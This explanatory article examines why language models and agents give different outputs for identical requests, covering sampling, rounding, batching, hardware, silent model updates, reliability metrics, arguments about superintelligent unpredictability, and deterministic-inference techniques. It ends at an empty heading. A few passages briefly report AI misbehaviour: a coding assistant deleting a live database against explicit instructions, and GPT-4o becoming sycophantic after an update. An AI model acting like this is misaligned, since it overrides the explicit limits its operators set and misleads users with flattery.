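# Unpredictable and Non-Reproducible AI Behaviour as a Safety Problem

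## What it means for an AI system to be unpredictable

An AI system is unpredictable when the people who build or use it cannot tell in advance what it will do with a request. The most common sign is variation. For example, a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, or a coding assistant given the same job twice finishes it only once. Ordinary software sometimes behaves like this too, but programmers treat it as a bug and look for the cause. In systems built on language models, which is most of what people now call AI, some variation is part of the normal design. Engineers usually decide that a machine is safe by testing it and trusting that it will behave the same way in use, which is harder to justify when its behaviour varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 80,000 people by the AI developer Anthropic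 in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI.

### From tokens to actions

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", the token for Canberra might get 0.90 and the token for Sydney 0.06, with thousands of others sharing the rest. The program that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in to get the next one. This random draw is called sampling, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, gives it as the reason ChatGPT answers a repeated question differently. In the example above, the program would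 draw Sydney about six times in a hundred, and the model would then compute every later token's probabilities from text that contains the mistake.

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each token. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and about 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 2. At T = 0 the program skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines reports that commercial services return varying text even at this setting. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a small rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of reasoning.

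An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a task. Suppose a customer wants to move a flight. The surrounding program, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the harness, gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as a database search and a booking function. The model calls a tool by generating text in a format the harness recognises. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model generates a closing message. One complete attempt is a run, which some researchers call a "trial" or "sample".

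Two runs of an agent can diverge at any step, and Anthropic points out that mistakes can propagate and compound. For example, suppose a job has twenty steps and each succeeds with probability 0.99. If the steps fail independently and no errors are repaired, the whole job succeeds about 82% of the time. Agents sometimes catch and fix their own errors, so the real figure may be higher.

### Four properties that share a name

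Someone who complains that an AI system is unpredictable may have any of four things in mind.

An AI system can be unpredictable because it lacks bit-for-bit repeatability, which means that the same request, model and settings give the same output down to the last character. Engineers call running a model with this property deterministic inference. Consistency is a weaker requirement that repeated runs under the same conditions have the same outcome, even if the system's wording or steps differ. Robustness is how far performance holds up when wording, tools or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Predictability, in the narrow sense, is how well someone, or the system itself, can tell in advance when the system will fail. Reliability is the umbrella term for consistency, robustness and predictability, and is distinct from average accuracy.

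Rabanser and colleagues arrived at much the same division by surveying how aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing treat reliability. They add safety, which they define only as how often a system breaks its constraints and how bad the consequences are. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

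A system can have one of the four properties without another. For example, a calculator program with a bug that makes it return 6 for 2 + 3 is repeatable and consistent, and anyone who knows about the bug can predict the failure. The answer is still wrong, so making a system deterministic is not enough to make it useful.

An agent that handles refunds can produce consistent outcomes without being repeatable. It might look up the order before the customer on one run and do the reverse on the next, and its messages might never match word for word, but it sends the right amount to the right account each time. Most customers would never notice these differences, but an auditor might, so Rabanser and colleagues score the similarity of an agent's paths separately from the similarity of its results.

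A system can be perfectly repeatable and consistent without being robust. A subscription chatbot might always process "cancel my subscription" correctly but always mishandle "end my plan". Testing only the first request, even a thousand times, would not reveal the problem.

An agent that fails on a third of its runs can still be usable if it reports low confidence on those runs and a person takes them over. It is usable because its failures are predictable. Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination means that confidence is higher on successes than on failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every run is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify the 20% of runs that fail.

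Variation is not always a fault. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that a creative writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible at its job. They worry about automation, where an agent acts without anyone reviewing the result first.

### Two agents with the same average

Average accuracy hides most of this unpredictability, but two measures reveal some of it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Code-generation researchers were already using pass@k, which suits tasks where automatic tests can pick out a good program from several attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because a shop or an airline needs the same request to be handled correctly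 for every customer.

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its runs are independent, pass^k for that task is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score for a set of tasks is the average of these values. For example, agent A might succeed with probability 0.8 on each of ten tasks, while agent B always solves eight of them and always fails the other two.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
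| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1.00 |

For A, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8^5, or 0.33, and the chance of five failures in a row is 0.2^5, or about 3 in 10,000. For B, the number of runs makes no difference. The last row shows Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. It equals 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 when it has an even chance of success on every run.

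Agent A is much better if a quick test can recognise a correct result and a failed attempt does no damage, because its owner can run it five times and keep whatever passes. B is better if nobody can check the result, or if a failed attempt does harm, such as sending money to the wrong person. B's owner can find out which two tasks it fails and give those to somebody else, which isn't possible with A because it has no fixed set of tasks it fails. A benchmark that runs each task once would not reveal this difference, because B scores eight out of ten and A's most likely score is also eight.

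Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that pass^k has to be computed for each task and then averaged, because a pooled average no longer contains the differences between tasks. Raising the overall average to the kth power gives 0.33 for B, when the true value is 0.80. Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on retail tasks, it succeeded about 61% of the time, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent must therefore have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks, with its failures concentrated in the others.

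In practice, testers don't know p and have to estimate it. Yao and colleagues calculate the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain no failure. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, that is 56 of 252 groups, or 0.22. Putting the observed success rate of 0.8 into the formula gives 0.33, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates on average. They add that even a perfect record over a limited number of runs does not establish that p is 1.

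### When the surprise comes from skill

An older argument that advanced AI must be unpredictable does not depend on randomness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of machines smarter than people, set it out in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), which starts with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A weak player cannot guess Kasparov's next move but can say with some confidence how the game will end. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn but knows where they will end up.

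Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character and was told by an editor that nobody could. The entry's central argument is that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict all its moves, although they knew it would try to win.

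Arbital uses an imaginary player, RandomBlue, to distinguish this kind of unpredictability from noise. An observer writes down the probability of each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to these probabilities. The observer is then equally uncertain about each player's next move. But when Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, it has probably found something good that the observer missed, whereas an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

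Readers fairly objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) that unpredictable actions with a predictable outcome do not prove skill. An opponent who moves completely at random is also unpredictable from move to move, but predictably loses. Another commenter, on *Belief in Intelligence*, compared the airport trip to a thermostat, which keeps a room at a known temperature even though nobody knows when the heating will switch on next week. On this account, it is no mystery that the outcome can be predicted when the actions cannot. The system picks its actions to produce a result, so it is enough to know what that result is and that the system can produce it.

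People watching an agent need to know the goal and see the result to tell whether a surprising action is the Deep Blue kind or the RandomBlue kind. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 surprised people by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The model got the customer a better solution than the test's designers had allowed for, so it failed the test. Rabanser and colleagues recall another surprise, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

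In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) uses a proof by contradiction to argue that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict those decisions, they could make them too, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The proof covers less than the paper's title suggests. It concerns only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical prediction can still beat chance. It also assumes that the predictor works unaided. Someone with a copy of the system and deterministic inference could run the copy first and read off the answer, which takes no special intelligence. Arbital concedes that the argument may fail in very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best play. The proof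 also does not cover systems that are less capable than people but still unpredictable, such as an agent that handles refunds worse than a person would.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible. This assumes that safety depends on foreseeing each action, which seems doubtful. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice facing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine every move the program might make, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. A limit like this holds even for moves that nobody foresaw.

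Confidence about outcomes also has limits. The research group AI Impacts notes that in chaotic systems a small uncertainty at the start makes detailed prediction impossible for any intelligence, so some things are beyond even a skilled agent's control. A more ordinary limit is that the airport passenger has to know certain things about the driver.

### Misalignment and unreliability

The passenger can predict the arrival because the friend wants them to catch the flight, can drive, and knows the way. Misalignment is a failure of motive, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it may do so very consistently. An unreliable system may have exactly the aim its developers wanted but lack the ability to achieve it every time, so it succeeds on some runs and fails on others, with no warning about which.

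Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI has been about misalignment. Researchers disagree over how much of the danger comes from unreliability, and whether it is a safety problem of its own or a quality defect that will fade as systems improve. Whichever view is right, there is also a practical question of what assurance anyone can give about a system whose behaviour cannot be repeated exactly, since testing, accident investigation and certification all depend on being able to repeat what a machine did.

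## Why identical requests get different answers

To reproduce a language model's output, an engineer has to hold constant everything that affected it. That includes the random draw of each token, how the chip rounds numbers, the other requests on the server, the hardware, the version of the model and, for an agent, whatever its tools return. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the random draw.

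### The random draw

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, shows how a token is drawn using the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps. The example treats each step as a single token to keep the arithmetic short. The model gives a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order, 0.202 to escalating the case, 0.142 to asking a question and 0.019 to refusing. The program lays these probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and generates a number in that range. A number below 0.637 selects the lookup, and one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects escalation.

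The generated number only looks random. It comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a fixed but irregular sequence. Two copies of a model that start with the same seed and text, and do exactly the same arithmetic, will draw the same tokens. Hydari and Iqbal provide code that demonstrates this with two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor. Some commercial services also accept a seed, but they promise only a best effort at repeating the answer because they cannot guarantee identical arithmetic.

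### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines illustrates the consequences with an imaginary format that keeps three decimal digits. In this format, 1230 + 4 equals 1230, because the computer rounds 1234 to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 three times in a row still gives 1230. But if the computer adds the three 4s first, it gets 12, and 1230 + 12 is 1242, which it rounds to 1240. Floating-point addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

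Real chips do the same thing in binary. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.008. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same then happens with 0.0027. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven decimal digits, both orders give the same answer.

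Each token takes billions of additions, so there are many opportunities for rounding differences. Rounding causes variation only when the order of the additions changes, because the same numbers added in the same order always produce the same error.

### Server load

Engineers have often attributed differing answers to timing, an explanation that Thinking Machines rejects. Language models mostly run on GPUs, chips that divide work among many cores. If each core added its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which core finished first. Thinking Machines quotes a version of this explanation from Yuan and colleagues.

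First-come-first-served addition, in which GPU cores add their numbers in whatever order they finish, does not explain why identical requests get different answers. A program that multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gets a bit-for-bit identical result every time, although many cores are working at once. The routines that generate text also hardly ever add numbers this way. Their programmers either give each core a whole sum or split the sum into parts and combine them in a fixed order. Thinking Machines found only one common routine in language models where avoiding first-come-first-served addition noticeably slows the work, and that routine is used in training, not in answering requests.

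Thinking Machines attributes the differences to batching instead. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the chip, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. When the batch is large, each core can do a complete sum for one request. When it is small, the program splits each sum between several cores, because some would otherwise be idle. In the three-digit example, one core adding 1230, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1230. If two cores each add half the numbers, one gets 1230 and the other gets 8, and their total, 1238, rounds to 1240.

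Server load changes the batch size, the batch size changes the order in which numbers are added, and that order changes the scores the model computes for each token. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because temperature only affects how the program picks a token from the scores. The server is still deterministic in a narrow sense, since an identical set of requests would get identical answers. But users can't see or choose the other requests in the batch, so the service is unpredictable to them.

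In September 2025 Thinking Machines reported sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company switched to arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

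Removing the dependence on batch size removed all of the variation, which is strong evidence for the diagnosis. But the test used one prompt and one model on a server that the company controlled, and commercial services have other possible sources of variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that such services are likely to send successive requests to different GPUs. They repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned for the next token kept fluctuating around a steady average.

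*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports a more direct test of batch size. Reducing the batch size from 16 problems to 8 changed a small model's answers to 21% of 256 school maths problems. The model ran in an unusual mode that feeds a blend of several tokens back into the network instead of a single token, and this seems to have magnified the effect. When both runs received the same recorded blends, only 6% of the answers changed.

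In some large models, answers can depend on the batch in a second way. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the model chooses these sub-networks by fixed rules rather than at random, but that in a busy service the choice can depend on what else is in the batch and how evenly the work is spread.

### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

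Most rounding differences never affect the text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, using four models and four kinds of chip. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely candidates for each token. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large shifts occurred where a token's probability was between 0.1 and 0.9.

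Rounding errors in the scores affect a token's probability most when the leading candidates are close, because of the formula that converts scores to probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of one is p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is its score minus the other's. A small change δ in d changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If rounding shifts d by 0.02, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.005, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.0002. Fu and colleagues found that the noise in the scores was about the same size everywhere, so it matters only when two or more tokens have similar probabilities. The noise was also similar in all four models and on all four chips. They infer that a model's answers will vary less if one next token is usually much more probable than the others, or if the answers are short.

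At temperature zero, the text changes only if rounding swaps the top two tokens. Yuan and colleagues observed this in two runs that had been identical until then. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the program chose "know". In the other, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have". The two runs were then continuing different text, so their answers could have diverged further even if all the later arithmetic had been exact.

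Reasoning models generate a long passage of working before they answer. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely next tokens in these models often have almost the same probability. A passage of several thousand tokens therefore has many places where the two could swap rank.

The network can also enlarge or erase a rounding error before any token is chosen. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) traced errors through a language model's layers of calculation and found that in the early layers a tiny error either grows rapidly or disappears completely. Errors below a certain threshold disappear and leave the output unchanged. The threshold depends on the input, which may help explain why some requests get the same answer every time while others do not.

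### Hardware and numerical precision

Running the same model on different equipment also changes the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each setup in BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format with slightly more digits than BF16) and FP32. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 setups for two of the models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

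| Model and measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), accuracy in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), answer length in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning), accuracy in percentage points | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning), answer length in tokens | 211 | 48 | 0 |

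The nine-point spread amounts to only about three problems, because the set has just 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about one point. The answers themselves were much less stable. In BF16, over 90% of them diverged at some point between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between steady averages and changing answers in diffusion language models, which do not generate text one token at a time.

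Yuan and colleagues compared different setups, not repeated requests to a single setup. Their figures therefore show how much a result might change when another laboratory tries to reproduce it, but are weaker evidence of how much one service varies from hour to hour. Using four GPUs tended to cause more variation than using two, possibly because the chips split the sums in more ways. The effect of batch size is less clear, because Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with small batches, while Fu and colleagues, who used a single GPU, found more with large ones.

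FP32 would remove nearly all of this variation, but it doubles the memory and time a model needs, so it is impractical for many commercial services.

### Changes behind a fixed name

Customers of a hosted model request it by name, and the provider decides which system handles the request. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), the provider can change the model itself, its standing instructions, the filters that block misuse, the sampling settings, the software and the hardware, all without changing the name. These changes need not be dishonest. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a way to detect secret model substitution, reports that honest providers also apply undocumented settings, such as penalties for repeating words.

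In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually eager to agree with them. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

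OpenAI also offers dated model names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that are supposed to stay fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 requests to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. Each reply came with a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration that served the request. The four dated names each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of the replies from any name. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint, and its newer interface leaves it out.

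A fingerprint can change without any change in the model or its behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in the output itself by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models from 10 providers over more than four months in 2025. To separate real changes from ordinary noise, they compared average token probabilities from one day to the next and flagged only unusually large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI. This suggests that many of the fingerprints Ristea and Mavroudis collected reflect routine switching between machines. However, the two studies cover different months, and the strict threshold Chauvin and colleagues used would miss small changes.

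Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, so a customer might expect them to be the same everywhere. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and the other two would not give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

### Tools, websites and the agent's path

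An agent can face a different situation when it gets the same request again, because the time has changed and the databases and websites it consults may have changed too. A search may return new results, or a booking system may take too long to respond, causing the harness to try again or give up. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a seed cannot keep a web page from changing or prevent a timeout. The model's input may also differ if the harness adds stored notes or retrieved documents to the request.

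Some of this variation is desirable. If a parcel arrived between two runs, a refund agent should treat the second request differently. But without a record of what the tools returned, no one can later work out whether the model or the data caused a change in behaviour.

Agents also turn small differences in text into different actions. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, an agent writes a database query that selects only "active" customers on one run, and both "active" and "pending" customers on the next. The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different lists of customers.

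In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems and compared runs of the same problem token by token. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence by a few dozen tokens, in runs many thousands of tokens long. For an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature of 1 and token 56 at zero. For one built on Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the recommended temperature of 0.6 and token 32 at zero.

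Many first differences between runs are surely harmless changes of wording, but some affect the result. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which Qwen3-32B had to fix a problem in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one planned to "search" for a particular piece of code, and the other planned to "check" Django's source code. The first agent searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem. The example shows that an agent can succeed or fail on the same task with the same request, model and settings, though one example can't show how often a change of wording decides the outcome.

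### Who can control the variation

How much of this anyone can control depends largely on who runs the model. The table compares a customer of a hosted service with someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

| Source of variation | Customer of a hosted service | Someone running their own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Can usually set the temperature, and sometimes a seed | Full control |
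| Batching and order of addition | No control | Can fix the batch size or use special routines |
| Hardware and precision | No control | Can keep the same chips and number format |
| Changes to the model | Can ask for a dated version, but not confirm what it contains | Can keep the same files |
| Tools and websites | Can replay recorded results in tests | Can replay recorded results in tests |

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives a rough idea of the difference in practice. When identical requests were repeated at temperature zero, OpenAI's hosted gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time, compared with less than a tenth for the open-weight llama3.1-8b. The gap can't be attributed to hosting alone, because the models are different. But the paper cites earlier comparisons in which local copies repeated their outputs once researchers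 fixed the seeds, batch sizes and sampling settings, while hosted services often added variation of their own.

Customers cannot easily check what a provider has done, either. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs token probabilities, but only 23% of the hosted models they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, returned them. A provider could control the batching, the hardware and the model version, though this would make the service somewhat slower and more expensive. Nobody fully controls the tools and websites an agent uses in live operation, because they belong to many organisations and change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

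## Making a model's outputs repeatable, and what that leaves unsolved

Engineers who control the servers can make a language model's outputs repeatable. They have to fix the random seed, which is easy, and do every addition in the same order however busy the service is, which slows the model down.

### Keeping the order of addition fixed

A kernel is a routine that runs on a GPU. It is batch-invariant if it computes exactly the same result for a request whatever the batch size. Most steps in a language model already have this property because they treat each number separately. Thinking Machines identified three operations that needed new kernels because they add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

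Normalisation rescales the list of numbers representing each token, using the sum of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel always gives a token's whole list to one core. Each core works through several lists in turn when the batch is large, but if there are too few lists to go around, the kernel leaves some cores idle instead of splitting a list across several cores.

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of a model's arithmetic. An ordinary library divides this work differently depending on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines divided it the same way for every batch, which reduced the speed by about 20%.

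During attention, the network draws on all the earlier tokens to process the current one. It adds up a contribution from each token, which would take one core too long in a long conversation, so the kernel splits the sum across several cores. Ordinary kernels set the number of pieces to keep the cores busy, then divide the tokens equally. For example, 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of a piece instead. If the size is 256, 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

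These kernels make the scores repeatable, but above temperature zero the program also has to repeat the random draw. For this, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a method used in SGLang, which is, along with vLLM, one of the main open-source programs for serving language models. SGLang uses the seed to compute a noise value g for every token in the vocabulary, and picks the token with the largest value of

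z/T + g, where g = −ln(−ln u)

Here z is the token's score, T is the temperature, and u is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 that depends on the seed. Statisticians call this Gumbel noise, and its distribution makes the program pick each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Inference can therefore be deterministic at temperatures above zero, and different seeds still produce varied answers.

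Making outputs repeatable slows a model down less than it did at first. Thinking Machines timed 1,000 short answers from a small model on one GPU. They took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant kernels, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS reports that SGLang's deterministic mode takes about 34% longer than its normal mode on average with its two faster attention kernels. The slowdown in individual tests, including those with a slower third kernel, ranged from 24% to 55%. LMSYS still recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

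### Generating quickly and checking afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those from users who don't need repeatable answers. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this slowdown in SGLang. A batch of ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. But if the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch in deterministic mode, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

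LLM-42 is their alternative. It uses ordinary kernels to generate text and then checks the result. This works because a rounding difference seldom changes a token, and because most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the total amount of input is the same. The server handles a deterministic request as follows:

1. It processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other users' prompts, so the first token of the answer is repeatable.
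2. It generates a further 32 to 64 tokens at full speed, alongside whatever other requests are in the batch, but does not send them to the user yet.
3. It runs the same model over those tokens again in a single pass. The pass always contains the same number of tokens, with dummy tokens filling any gaps, so the order of addition never changes.
4. It compares the two sets of tokens. If they all match, it releases them. If they don't, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the checking pass, and discards the rest.
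5. It replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass, and continues from the last token it kept.

Suppose the server quickly generates "was born in Queens, New York", but the checking pass produces "New" where the first version had "Queens". The server keeps "was born in", adds "New", and generates the rest again. Every checking pass yields at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck.

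Checking is fast because a model can process many known tokens at once much faster than it can generate them one by one. When one of eleven requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% less than the ordinary mode. When every request had to be deterministic, it beat SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

The speed tests used only one model, with 8 billion parameters. In the prototype, each checking pass briefly halts every request on the server. LLM-42 also cannot reuse stored work from earlier turns of a conversation. That could be a serious drawback for agents, which send the model a growing history at every step.

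### A definition and a proof

Besides varying the batch size, a busy server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define deterministic inference in a way that covers all these variations. On a fixed installation, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting random state must get identical scores and tokens at every position that both reach.

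To put this in symbols, let W be the fixed configuration, meaning the model's weights, the number format, and everything about the hardware and software that affects the results. Let T be one stretch of the server's operation, and let view(r, T) be the list of scores and tokens that the server produces for request r during T. The system is deterministic if, for any T₁ and T₂ under the same W, and any new requests r₁ and r₂,

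prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂) and sampler₀(r₁) = sampler₀(r₂)

together imply that

view(r₁, T₁) ⊑ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ⊑ view(r₁, T₁)

Here sampler₀ is the starting random state, and ⊑ means "is the same as, or is the beginning of". The definition allows one list to be shorter because the server may not have finished one of the answers. Scores count as equal only if every bit matches, so the definition is stricter than requiring the same text.

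Qin and colleagues used this standard to test the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention kernels, FA3 and Triton. They changed how the server handled a prompt and compared the scores for the next token. The table shows how many comparisons matched for Gemma3-4B, a small Google model.

| System and attention kernel | Different batches | Prompt processed in different pieces | Text processed all at once or token by token | Stored results reused or not |
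|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

With another model, Llama3.1-8B, three of the four existing configurations matched in every comparison. Gemma3-4B is harder to make repeatable, partly because some of its attention covers only a window of recent tokens. How FA3 handles the window depends on a length limit shared by the whole batch, so one user's long prompt can change the arithmetic for another user's short one.

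These tests show that a mode labelled deterministic may be so for one model and not for another. They don't show that users of these modes would often see different text, because the comparisons counted any difference in the scores, and most such differences are too small to change a token. The prompts were also random strings of tokens, with lengths chosen near the points where a server changes its method. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. *Batch-invariance*, a student report by Yang, In and Zhang (2025), gives a similar result for vLLM's first version. None of the small models tested was batch-invariant, but the tests did not include the model for which vLLM's developers had claimed success.

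Qin and colleagues designed a new serving program, Vosti, to meet their definition, and they prove mathematically that it does. The part of the proof on scheduling and storage shows that every stored result equals what the model would compute from scratch, so the scores depend only on the request's own text. The part on the kernels shows that they perform the same operations in the same order for a given token, whatever else is in the batch. A computer checks both parts. The proof for the main program is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of working code. Vosti also passed all 5,488 test comparisons on seven models.

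Vosti generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' normal modes. It runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest models. The proof also assumes that the compiler and chip work correctly, and does not guarantee the same result on different hardware. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the result, because GPUs that share a model split its sums between them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes this as a problem that batch-invariant kernels do not solve, and proposes kernels to solve it.

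### What repeatability is good for

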